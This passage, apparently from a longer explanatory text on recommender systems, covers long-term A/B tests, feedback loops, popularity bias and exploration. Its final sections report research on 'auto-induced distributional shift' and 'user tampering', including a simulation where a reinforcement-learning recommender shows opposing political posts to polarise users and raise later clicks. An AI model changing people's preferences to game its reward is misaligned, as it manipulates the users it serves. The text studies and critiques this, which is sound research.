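Hohnhold and colleagues applied this method to ten changes to the number and ranking of search ads. Each time, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, along a roughly exponential curve like the one in the notification example. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper that presents the full study, reports that whether users developed blindness or sightedness depended on how relevant the earlier ads had been and how good the pages they linked to were. Quality measures available early could therefore predict the slow effect. But each data point required a study of about three months, so the predictive models rest on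 few observations. The effects of changes to page design also proved much harder to predict.

As a result, Google altered the auction that decides which ads appear in 2011, to take account of how showing an ad affects users' later behaviour, and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, an essay that reviews research on ads and website use, quotes the conference paper's account of one of these launches. Google extended the change to another tenth of its traffic each week for ten weeks, and compared each tenth with a holdout group that did not get the change. Click rates jumped at launch and then kept climbing. At any given date, the groups that had seen fewer ads for the longest time clicked most, which is hard to explain unless users were learning.

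This is strong evidence that people learn how much attention ads deserve, but not that ads make them leave. Google's researchers found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks each user brought to the search engine. They suspected this was because Google already paid attention to ad quality.

### Fifteen months to settle

An experiment at the music service Pandora found that people left. Goli, Huang and colleagues describe it in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024). Pandora followed nearly 35 million listeners for 21 months from June 2014. Nine groups each got a different ad schedule, combining three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. A larger control group kept the normal schedule. Because Pandora could not always find a suitable advertiser, the heaviest schedule delivered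 only 84 per cent more ads per hour than the lightest.

By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced total listening by 2.1 per cent. The gap in listening between the groups grew for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off. A 1 per cent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 per cent in the first month and 0.07 per cent by the end, so a month-long test would have shown that ads reduced listening but missed more than two-thirds of the reduction.

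Goli and colleagues also broke down the decline in listening hours. Only 18 per cent came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service, while 42 per cent came from people listening on fewer days and 40 per cent from people who did not listen at all in the final month. A team that tracked only session length would have missed most of the effect, even after 21 months.

How long a test needs to run depends on the metric as well as the change being tested. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that it again took over a year for listening to settle, but less than six months for subscriptions to the ad-free version.

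### From prompts and ads to ranked feeds

Notifications and ads are unusually easy for users to learn about. Notifications interrupt people, who can turn them off. Ads are labelled and often appear in the same places, so users can learn a simple rule, such as skipping the top of the page. When a new ranking formula changes the mix of posts in a feed, however, users cannot tell which posts it added. They may just find the app a little less rewarding, which could take longer to affect their behaviour.

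Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, varied the number of ads in LinkedIn's home page feed. By Gwern's account, the experiment compared the normal rate of one ad in every six items with one in three and one in nine. More ads reduced use of the feed, but most of the effect appeared early in the three-month test, unlike at Pandora.

The best evidence comes from changes to ranking itself. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important of these terms had lowered the ranking of clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month this group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active. YouTube made the opposite change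 when it lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

These are the closest feed equivalents of the Google result, because clickbait also leads users to expect something that the page doesn't provide. Similarly, when Microsoft's Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results, those users first worked harder to complete their tasks, then gradually came back less often.

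Other ranking changes have effects that grow without changing direction. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more diverse, the number of people watching each day rose, and the gain grew over more than four months. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a largely chronological feed. Their time on the service was down 3 per cent after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended.

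Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop of industry experts, most of whom did not consider reversals a common problem. They agreed that the published literature exaggerates reversals because they make better stories, and expected them mainly when a change affects content quality, prices, or how aggressively a game charges its players. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95 per cent of cases. Microsoft's researchers could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

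These figures are reassuring about ordinary changes but are weaker evidence about changes whose effects appear slowly. The hypothetical notification would still show a gain of 0.5 per cent at two months, so it would count as a case where the early decision was right. Requiring statistical significance at both dates also excludes any reversal too small for the test to confirm. Long-running experiments are not a random sample either, because teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence is scarce.

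If a routine ranking change raises visits in week two, a team can reasonably assume it will still raise them in a year, though perhaps by a different amount. That assumption is much less safe when the change gains clicks by letting in worse content, as at Facebook. Click-based launch tests tend to favour such changes.

### Running a long holdout

Before a long holdout starts, the team checks that the groups have behaved alike so far and decides which metrics to read, when to read them, and how long to run the test. If the effect follows an exponential curve with the 60-day constant in the example, 95 per cent of the change will have happened by day 180, while at Pandora the team would have had to wait more than a year. By giving both groups the same system for a final period, the team can separate what users have learned from what they are currently seeing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender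 System Interventions* (2026) also tracks users for weeks after a one-week treatment of reminder videos.

The team also has to decide what to hold back. It can measure one feature's effect by withholding only that feature, but if it withholds every launch for six months, it can measure only their combined effect and not which launch caused it. Teams often keep improving the new version while the test runs, so the result combines the effects of several versions.

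During a holdout, engineers must keep the old version working, and if the change is an improvement, the users in the holdout go without it. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven platforms have nevertheless run single-feature experiments for three months or longer. Companies also need some long experiments to check their surrogate metrics, the early measurements they use to predict later outcomes.

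**Users who leave** can make a harmful change look good. Suppose each group in an experiment starts with 800 people who visit on 20 days a month and 200 who visit on five. The change drives away half of the occasional visitors and affects nobody else. The average for active users rises from 17 days a month to 18.3, although total visits fall by 3 per cent. Dividing by everyone assigned to the group, and counting those who left as zero, corrects the error.

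That is hard to do when a website recognises people only by cookies, the small files it stores in their browsers. Someone who deletes the cookie appears to have left, and is then counted as a new user who may be assigned to the other group. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that such problems can produce differences or apparent trends that have little to do with the change under test. Short tests have a related weakness, because they mostly include people who use the service often.

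**Novelty effects** distort the early weeks of a test. One platform at the workshop discards the first few days of data, though participants disagreed about how often novelty would change a decision. This would not help with the invented notification, whose effect takes months to fade. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, 2026) combines groups of users who joined a test at different times and fits a decay curve to estimate the final effect. The method also estimates the value lost when users leave, since a change can look good at first and neutral later but still drive users away. The forecast depends on choosing the right kind of curve, and two weeks of data fit both columns of the notification table almost equally well.

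**Low statistical power** is a problem even for the largest platforms. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual significance threshold, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 16 × (c/d)²

people, where d is the relative change and c is the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean. If c is two-thirds, detecting a 1 per cent change takes about 70,000 people per group. Pandora's published standard errors imply that c was about 3.3 for listening hours in the final month, partly because fewer than half of the enrolled listeners were still active. At that level, a 1 per cent change takes about 1.7 million people per group, and each of Pandora's test groups had 1.8 million. Counting people who left as zero removes a bias but makes the metric noisier.

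Surveys have even less power, because few people answer them. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a small share of its users (0.5 per cent in 2022). In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) asked 53,166 people with and without ads whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum of money, and paid some of them to do so. Users with ads had spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. The median price they put on a month's access was $31.04, against $31.95 for users without ads, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 per cent or more, so it can't rule out that ads reduce the service's value to users by a few per cent. It also surveyed only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it missed anyone whom ads had already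 driven away.

**Contact between the groups** usually makes a difference look smaller than it is. If a new ranking leads people to comment more, some of those comments reach friends in the holdout, who then become more active too. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a four-week test of recommendations designed to keep users from leaving the job-matching site Wantedly Visit. Each group had about 20,000 user observations, but the paper cautions that exposure across the groups may have contaminated the estimate.

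One solution is to switch everyone at once. Gwern turned banner ads on and off across a whole website in random two-day blocks for most of 2017, so that the result would include any effect on how often readers shared its pages. The ads reduced total traffic by an estimated 9.7 per cent. But two-day blocks are too short to measure habits that take months to form, and using longer blocks leaves fewer to compare. Assigning whole communities to one version or the other allows a longer test, if people interact mostly within their own community.

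**Models trained on both groups' data** connect the groups in a less visible way. Suppose a new system recommends unknown creators. It loses some clicks on those who fail but finds a few good ones. If the old system trains on the same logs, it learns about the good ones without losing those clicks, so the test understates the new system's benefit. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias.

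Researchers found signs of spillover between countries in a large test that boosted recent content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the boost, those whose viewing had previously overlapped more with the boosted countries engaged more with the boosted content. Shared training data would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not randomise the overlap, so countries with similar tastes might have moved together anyway.

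One remedy is to train each system only on its own group's data, but *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that full separation is often infeasible. Separation also creates a new bias, because the model for a holdout with 1 per cent of users would be trained on 1 per cent of the data and would do badly for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues describe a compromise in which the two test groups are the same size and everyone else is left out of the comparison. Both models then have the same small amount of data, though neither performs as it would after a full launch. If the holdout's model keeps learning from everyone instead, the company measures how the old formula performs on data that the new one helped to produce.

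## How recommendations shape the data they learn from

A ranking model learns from logs that contain only responses to items shown by earlier versions of the system. If the system has never shown someone a sailing video, the logs have no record of that person watching or skipping one, so the model has to predict their interest from the behaviour of similar users. If it predicts low interest, the system keeps sailing videos out of their feed, and the next version trains on logs that still lack this information. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the behaviour that later models learn from.

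The loop corrects overestimates better than underestimates. When a model overestimates an item's appeal, the system shows the item, people skip it, and the next version lowers the estimate. But the system rarely shows items that the model underestimates, so it collects little data that could correct those errors.

### Two topics and one click each

Suppose a user likes jazz and cookery equally and clicks on either just as readily. The log starts with one click on each. The system chooses the topic of each new video at random, in proportion to past clicks. If the user next clicks on a jazz video, jazz has two of the three clicks, and the next video has a two-thirds chance of being about jazz.

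The chance that the next two clicks both go to jazz is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both go to cookery is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, any particular sequence of n clicks with k on jazz has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly k jazz clicks is 1/(n + 1) for every k. In the long run, jazz's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, because it matches drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

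Even though the user has no preference, there is a 20 per cent chance that one topic ends up with more than 90 per cent of the clicks. A split between 40 and 60 per cent is no more likely. Early clicks matter most because each new click moves the share by less than the last. If the log had started with ten clicks on each topic, each topic's final share would fall between 29 and 71 per cent in 95 cases out of 100.

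*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) uses a similar rule, in which the chance of recommending a type of video is proportional to how many videos of that type the user has already watched. It also assumes that users always follow recommendations, so every recommendation adds to the watch history that determines later ones.

The result changes when the user prefers one topic. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a general version of the urn, in which a topic's share of clicks tends to rise whenever its chance of getting the next click is greater than its current share. If the user clicks on jazz 10 per cent more readily than on cookery, jazz's chance is always greater than its share, so jazz eventually takes over completely. But by Franchini's growth equation, the total number of clicks would have to grow about 17 billion times for jazz to go from half of them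 to nine-tenths. If the user clicks on jazz twice as readily, the total has to grow only 45 times. So strong preferences become exaggerated, but luck decides between topics that the user likes about equally.

Dividing clicks by showings removes this problem. If jazz got 80 clicks from 800 showings and cookery got 20 from 200, both have a click rate of 10 per cent. Ranking models like those described earlier predict the chance that a user will click on an item they see, but they can still have too little data. Suppose the system shows each topic ten times and from then on always shows the one with the higher observed rate. If both topics have a true rate of 10 per cent, each has a 35 per cent chance of getting no clicks in its ten showings. The chance that exactly one of them gets no clicks is 45 per cent, and in that case the system never shows that topic again.

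### Users who become more alike

Real systems learn about each user from other users, so the loop can also affect how much people's choices overlap. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. At every step, ten new items appear and each user picks one item they have not had before, based on a nearly accurate estimate of how much they would enjoy it and on how high it is on the list. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knows what each user would enjoy.

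The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of items two users had both consumed by the number that at least one of them had consumed. People with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced. When they trained a recommender once, overlap rose slightly above that level and then returned to it. When they retrained it at every step, overlap kept growing, but users did not enjoy their choices more. The users who lost the most enjoyment compared with the ideal had generally also become most like their nearest neighbours.

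Retraining may not explain the whole difference. A recommender trained once knows only the items that existed at the time, and users never repeat an item, so they gradually move on to newer ones that it cannot rank. No platform has an ideal recommender, so doing worse than the ideal does not mean people would be better off without recommendations.

### Popular items that become more popular

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular, even for users who would prefer something else. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls the uneven popularity that already exists in the data "natural bias". The concern is that recommendations make it more uneven.

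In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop using about a million film ratings from 6,040 users of the site MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, had each simulated user pick a film from their recommendations, and added an estimated rating for it to the data. The average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three algorithms they tried, and the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user shrank.

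The effect of one round is small. If the recommended films are more popular than those in the log by an average of θ, adding K ratings to D existing ones raises the log's average popularity by Kθ/(D + K). With at most 6,040 new ratings added to a million, the increase is at most about 0.6 per cent of θ. But the next recommender starts from the higher average, so these increases can accumulate over many rounds.

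Women had supplied only a quarter of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres in women's profiles changed more than the mix in men's, and moved towards that of the whole population, which men's ratings dominated. Mansoury and colleagues stress that this is a change in what the system has recorded about users and may not be a change in what they like. The simulated users choose films only by their place in the list, not by taste. A real user who disliked the popular films could ignore them, so the simulation probably overstates the effect.

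Popularity bias also depends on which algorithm a platform uses. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach ran simulations of eight personalised algorithms on four film, music and shopping datasets. Some of the algorithms increased popularity bias over time. Two methods of re-ranking the lists reduced the bias for as long as the simulation ran, when the researchers set their strength appropriately. One method promotes less popular items, and the other matches the popularity of a user's past choices. The simulated users chose at random from a list of 30, so the study cannot show whether real people would welcome the less popular items.

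### Varied choices and concentrated demand

A recommender can broaden what each person chooses while sending everyone to the same few products. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported both effects in simulated Amazon purchases. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It simulated two years of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and of listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm, using eight recommenders that retrained every month, and varied how often users followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves.

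On Amazon, demand became more concentrated as more choices followed recommendations. The Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration, is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few account for nearly all sales. With one algorithm, it was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. When the share of choices that followed recommendations rose from 20 to 80 per cent, purchases of coffee increased by 36 per cent and those of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent. On Last.fm, concentration changed much less.

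Individual users generally spread their choices more evenly when they followed recommendations more often, especially on Last.fm. But their choices also became less evenly spread over the months, no matter how often they followed recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes, and that the gain in variety is an illusion.

The rates they tested include zero, though, and at that rate nobody follows the recommender, so it cannot have narrowed anyone's choices. A likelier cause is their rule for unaided choices, which takes 40 per cent of the candidates from the items each user has already chosen most. Comparing different rates at the same date isolates the recommender's effect better, and that comparison supports the 2025 result. The extra variety can still be shallow. With one algorithm on Last.fm, users mostly divided their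 listening more evenly among artists they already played.

### Interests that move with exposure

In all of these simulations, the recommender changes what people choose without changing what they like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) lets interests change too. The user has a level of interest μ in each item, which can be any positive or negative number. In the paper's simulation, the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click changes μ by a small step δ, and a showing without a click changes it by −δ.

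A user's interest is called weakly degenerate if it eventually passes every bound. This happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. The condition is easy to meet, even for an interest that tends to return to its old level, because a long enough run of chance steps in one direction will eventually carry it any distance. Strong degeneracy, in which interest moves toward an extreme and never comes back, has stricter conditions. The steps must have a maximum size, and interest must rise on average when it is already high and fall on average when it is already low.

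The simulation had 100 items and showed five at a time. About half of the items have a negative δ, so a click makes the user less interested in them, and that interest tends back towards zero. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but under their own rule this holds only for the other items. Every recommender except the random one quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure.

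In the paper's model, a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks. Random recommendations were slowest. Choosing items for how fast their appeal would grow, a strategy covered in the next section, was even faster than knowing the user's current interests. Better predictions therefore speed up the narrowing in this model. The paper has no data from real users, so it doesn't show whether their interests behave this way.

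### Showing items the model would not choose

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an item in order to learn about it even though the model does not rank it highest. In the jazz and cookery example, suppose the system picks the topic by a coin toss with probability ε and otherwise goes by past clicks. If jazz's current share is s, its chance of getting the next click is

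(1 − ε)s + ε/2

Franchini shows that when this chance has the form a + bs, with b below 1, the share moves towards a/(1 − b). Here that is one half, so any amount of exploration eventually restores the balance. This can take a very long time, because the expected distance from one half shrinks only in proportion to n^(−ε), where n is the number of clicks. Halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many clicks when ε is 0.1, and four times as many when ε is 0.5.

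Random showings help much sooner if the system records which showings were random. Out of 10,000 showings with ε at 0.1, about 500 of each topic are random. If the true click rate is 10 per cent, those 500 measure it to within about 2.6 percentage points, however lopsided the rest of the log is.

Engineers can also reweight the whole log by dividing each click by the probability that the system would show that item. If jazz had an 80 per cent chance of being shown and got 80 clicks, while cookery had a 20 per cent chance and got 20, both would count as 100 clicks. Chaney and colleagues tried such weighting in a preliminary test and found that it could make users less alike and raise the value they got. But reweighting cannot help with items the system never shows, and when an item's probability of being shown is very small, a single click counts for so much that the estimate becomes erratic.

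Other methods direct exploration towards the items with the least data. UCB (upper confidence bound), one of the learning recommenders that Jiang and colleagues tested, adds a bonus to each item's observed click rate, and the bonus shrinks as the item is shown more often. By step 10,000, the bonus is about 1.65 for an item with ten showings and 0.17 for one with a thousand. Since click rates cannot exceed 1, the rarely shown item ranks higher whatever the two items' click rates are. UCB also tries every new item once. In the simulation, it stopped the user's interests from becoming extreme when the pool of items kept growing, even if the growth was slowing down. Thompson sampling, which explores less, needed the pool to grow at a steady rate. A recommender that was given the user's interests and did no exploring failed to prevent extremes at every growth rate.

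A little randomness can also backfire. When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of noise to that recommender, users' interests moved to extremes faster, because the system came across items for which interest changed in larger steps. Only larger amounts of noise slowed this movement.

Exploration reduces clicks at first. If a platform gives 5 per cent of its slots to items that people click half as often, it loses 2.5 per cent of its clicks. A two-week A/B test measures that loss, but most of the benefit comes later, and the symbiosis bias described earlier can hide part of the benefit. Teams that approve changes based on short-term clicks are therefore likely to explore too little.

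### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Some of the best field evidence of this loop comes from a campaign to encourage people to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies the campaign, which ran on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform has more than 400 million daily users, who on average get about 400 recommended videos and spend 1.8 hours on the app each day. In spring 2022 it asked 28 celebrities to record short videos, most of them under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

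From 29 April to 6 May, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of its users. The boost ended for each person once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Everyone else had the usual ranking. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day. The two groups had behaved alike during the previous week.

During the campaign, the group with the boost had 14.75 per cent more late-night use and 2.18 per cent more overall use than the control group. Both groups spent the same amount of time on live streams, which the boosted ranking did not affect. The table's figures for the campaign differ slightly because they come from a separate weekly analysis with one observation per user.

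| Week | Overall use (%) | Late-night use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +2.1 | +13.8 |
| 1 week later | +0.9 | +6.9 |
| 4 weeks later | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| 8 weeks later | +0.4 | +3.6 |

The lasting rise in late-night use is well established, since even in week eight it was nearly four standard errors from zero. The rise in overall use is less certain. It was only about two standard errors from zero in each of the first six weeks after the campaign, and later too small to distinguish from chance.

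Only 18.5 per cent of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group, so the boost's effect on the people it reached must have been much larger than the average effect. The paper estimates that their late-night use rose by 93 per cent. But that percentage is relative to the average late-night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night that week. The people the boost reached were already using the app late at night, so their own use must have risen by a smaller percentage.

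### Evidence that the recommender had changed

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and related entertainment. Because it showed them few such videos, it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign showed them one, they responded, and the next versions of the model learned from the response. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration.

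Their formal model adds a penalty for changing the system. The platform forms a new estimate of the user's taste but acts on it only if it differs enough from the old one. In an invented example, a user's ideal share of celebrity videos is 0.5, the system's estimate is 0.2, and the platform ignores changes smaller than 0.1. Ordinary data move the estimate a fifth of the way to the ideal, to 0.26, so the feed stays the same. The campaign's data move it halfway, to 0.35, so the feed changes and stays changed after the boost ends.

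The platform's records support this. In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos made up a 3.9 per cent larger share of recommendations in the boosted group than in the control group, and anime videos a 2.5 per cent larger share. The shares for books and cars were 2.4 and 1.8 per cent smaller. These are relative changes, so gaming went from about 3.9 to 4.1 per cent of the feed. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign generally gained more.

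In almost every category, users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown. The increase was not concentrated in categories related to celebrity content, although it should have been if the reminders had worked like advertisements for that content. The researchers infer that the system had also become better at choosing videos within each category.

Another test gives only weak evidence that the system was learning about an interest it had underestimated. If it was, the feeds of people who already got plenty of celebrity videos should have changed least. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations did rise by 1.1 and 1.7 per cent in the two groups with moderate earlier exposure and hardly changed in the group with the most, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

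A change in people's routines could also explain part of the pattern. The platform's ranking depends partly on the time of day, and the boosted group used the app more after 1 a.m. If the app recommends more gaming and anime at that hour, those categories would take a larger share of the day's feed even if the model had learned nothing new about anyone. People who began staying up later during the campaign might also have kept doing so for weeks. The platform could have tested this by leaving the campaign week's responses out of the training data for a random half of the boosted group. The records make it likely that the recommender adapted, but without such a test they do not show how much of the extra use resulted from that.

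### Whether the users gained

Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between users and content, but leave open whether it made people better off. Their formal model assumes that people watch more when the match is better, so extra viewing always counts as an improvement in the model. In the two-selves model described earlier, more moreish content also increases viewing, but it can make a session less valuable. Either a better match or more moreish content could explain why users played a larger share of the recommended videos.

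A session's value to the user also depends on the time of day. In the two-selves model, a session of nine fairly moreish videos was worth 6 to the user when the time each video took was worth 1. If the user loses sleep instead, and that time is worth 1.6 per video, the same session is worth only 0.6, though the log would look identical. Some people on the app at 3 a.m. work shifts or cannot sleep anyway, and better recommendations may simply benefit them. But the platform launched the campaign because it thought too much late-night use was bad for its users, and on that view the campaign did harm.

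The reminders may have worked as intended for some people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2.4 per cent lower in the boosted group, though this could easily be due to chance.

The study did not measure sleep or satisfaction. Asking a random sample of both groups the next morning whether they were glad to have stayed up would have revealed more about their welfare than another month of usage data. The logs also cannot show whether people who watched more gaming videos after the campaign had liked them all along or came to like them because the feed kept offering them.

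## When changing the user raises the score

A recommender that can affect what people like can get more clicks in two ways. It can serve a user's existing interests better, or it can change the user so that they click more on the items it already has, and the log looks the same in both cases.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second route "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A distributional shift is a change in the data that a model receives. If a model trained on summer traffic has to predict crashes on snowy roads, the weather caused the shift. An auto-induced shift is one that the system's own outputs cause.

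A recommender can raise its score by changing who uses the site. A news site that promotes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones. If the readers who stay are easier to predict, its click predictions become more accurate, even though the model has learned nothing new about anyone. A recommender can also change what the same people are interested in. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false news story makes people think it is more accurate, which presumably makes them more interested in such content later.

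Both forms can be harmless or good. A system that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer, and so changes its own data as its designers hoped. Someone whose feed includes a few good beginners' chess videos may come to love chess. Pinterest deliberately encourages such changes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model whose training gives double weight to cases in which a user engaged with an image unlike any of their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who used the site for two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 per cent. Most people would probably welcome this change, though the test did not measure whether users did.

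### One objective, different horizons

Suppose a feed shows one item per step and is optimised for total clicks. A user clicks on calm items with probability 0.30, however many they see. Outrage items start at 0.20, but each one shown raises the probability for the next by 0.02, to a maximum of 0.60.

| Steps counted | Expected clicks, calm only | Expected clicks, outrage only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
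| 10 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 11 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 25.8 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 55.8 |

In ten steps, showing only calm items gets more clicks than showing only outrage. The two plans tie at 11 steps, and in 100 steps outrage gets nearly twice as many clicks. Mixing the two never beats the better pure plan, because each outrage item makes later ones more clickable, while the appeal of calm items doesn't change. Every row has the same objective and differs only in its horizon. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, choosing items for how fast their appeal would grow also drove interests to extremes fastest.

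If each showing adds g to the click probability for outrage items, they catch up with calm items after 1 + 0.2/g steps, which is 101 steps when g is 0.002 and 1,001 when g is 0.0002. The ceiling on that probability matters more than how fast it rises, because calm items would win at every horizon if the probability could never exceed 0.28. If the system has no fixed end point and instead multiplies the value of later clicks by γ per step, it shows calm items when γ is below about 0.84 and outrage items when γ is higher.

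Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present when a behaviour would raise the objective. They call the incentive revealed if the learning method would discover the behaviour with unlimited training, and hidden if it would not. Making this user like outrage raises the total over a hundred steps, so an incentive to do it is present. That incentive is hidden if the method learns only from the next click, and revealed if it learns from the total.

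### User tampering in a simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They use the term "user tampering" for cases where a system changes users' preferences because that makes later reward easier to get. Unlike reward tampering, in which a system alters how its own results are scored, user tampering leaves the scoring intact, and every click is real.

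Their formal definition starts from two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their logs are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A model of the process therefore needs a variable, θ, for the interests that the log does not capture. What people read can change θ. So the causal influence diagram, a graph of a system's decisions, the things they affect and the quantity being maximised, contains this path:

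recommendation → θ → later clicks → reward

User tampering is learnable if the system's recommendations can change θ and some such change would raise the system's expected reward. A system may not learn to tamper even when it could, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add a second definition. It compares the system's policy, its rule for what to recommend in each situation, with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. If the two policies differ in any situation, the system exploits user tampering.

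In the simulation, an agent recommended 30 political posts in a row to one of five simulated users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. The agent knew only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked. The researchers built in one effect on preferences, which was that a post from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each choice in each situation. The discount factor, γ, was 0.999, so the last click counted almost as much as the first.

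With left-wing users, the trained agent spent most of the first quarter testing their response to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It showed mostly centrist posts to the centrist user, whom opposing posts did not affect. The agent went through the same three phases with four users who were not part of its training.

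Losing a few clicks early can raise the total. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by 1.1, an invented figure. The first right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately but adds 0.04 to every left-wing post that follows, so eight of those make up the loss. Seven right-wing posts bring the user to the 75 per cent limit, and the whole run of 30 posts then yields about 18 clicks instead of 12.

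Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that chose the first ten posts at random and then used whichever source had done best. It earned about as much as the trained agent. They find this worrying, because training kept producing the tampering policy although a safer one scored nearly as well. But about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the crude policy polarises users too. Its score probably overstates what a harmless recommender could earn in this simulation.

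### Shifts without an incentive

If γ is zero, only the next click counts, and a change in θ affects only later ones. A short-horizon system therefore has no incentive to change anyone's interests, but it can still do so by accident. In the calm and outrage example, such a system would normally never show an outrage item. But if a big news story puts six of them in the feed, the chance of a click on the next one is 0.32, above the 0.30 for calm items, so the system shows outrage items from then on. It ends up where the hundred-step system does, without estimating any future clicks. If the story had produced only four outrage items, the feed would have gone back to calm ones.

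The sleep-reminder campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* may be a real case of this kind, if it changed users' tastes and not just the system's estimates of them.

Accidents like the six outrage items also show a weakness in Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition. If interests never moved, the user's chance of clicking would still be 0.20 after six outrage items, and the same training would lead the system to choose calm. Because the two policies differ, the short-horizon system exploits user tampering under the definition, even though its training counts no gain from the tampering. The definition covers any system that responds to its own influence, including one that did not seek that influence.

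Tuning ranking weights for return visits, as described earlier, can also reveal an incentive to change users, which the model's own training hides. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, adding this kind of outer tuning loop made users' interests drift earlier and faster.

### What counts as manipulation

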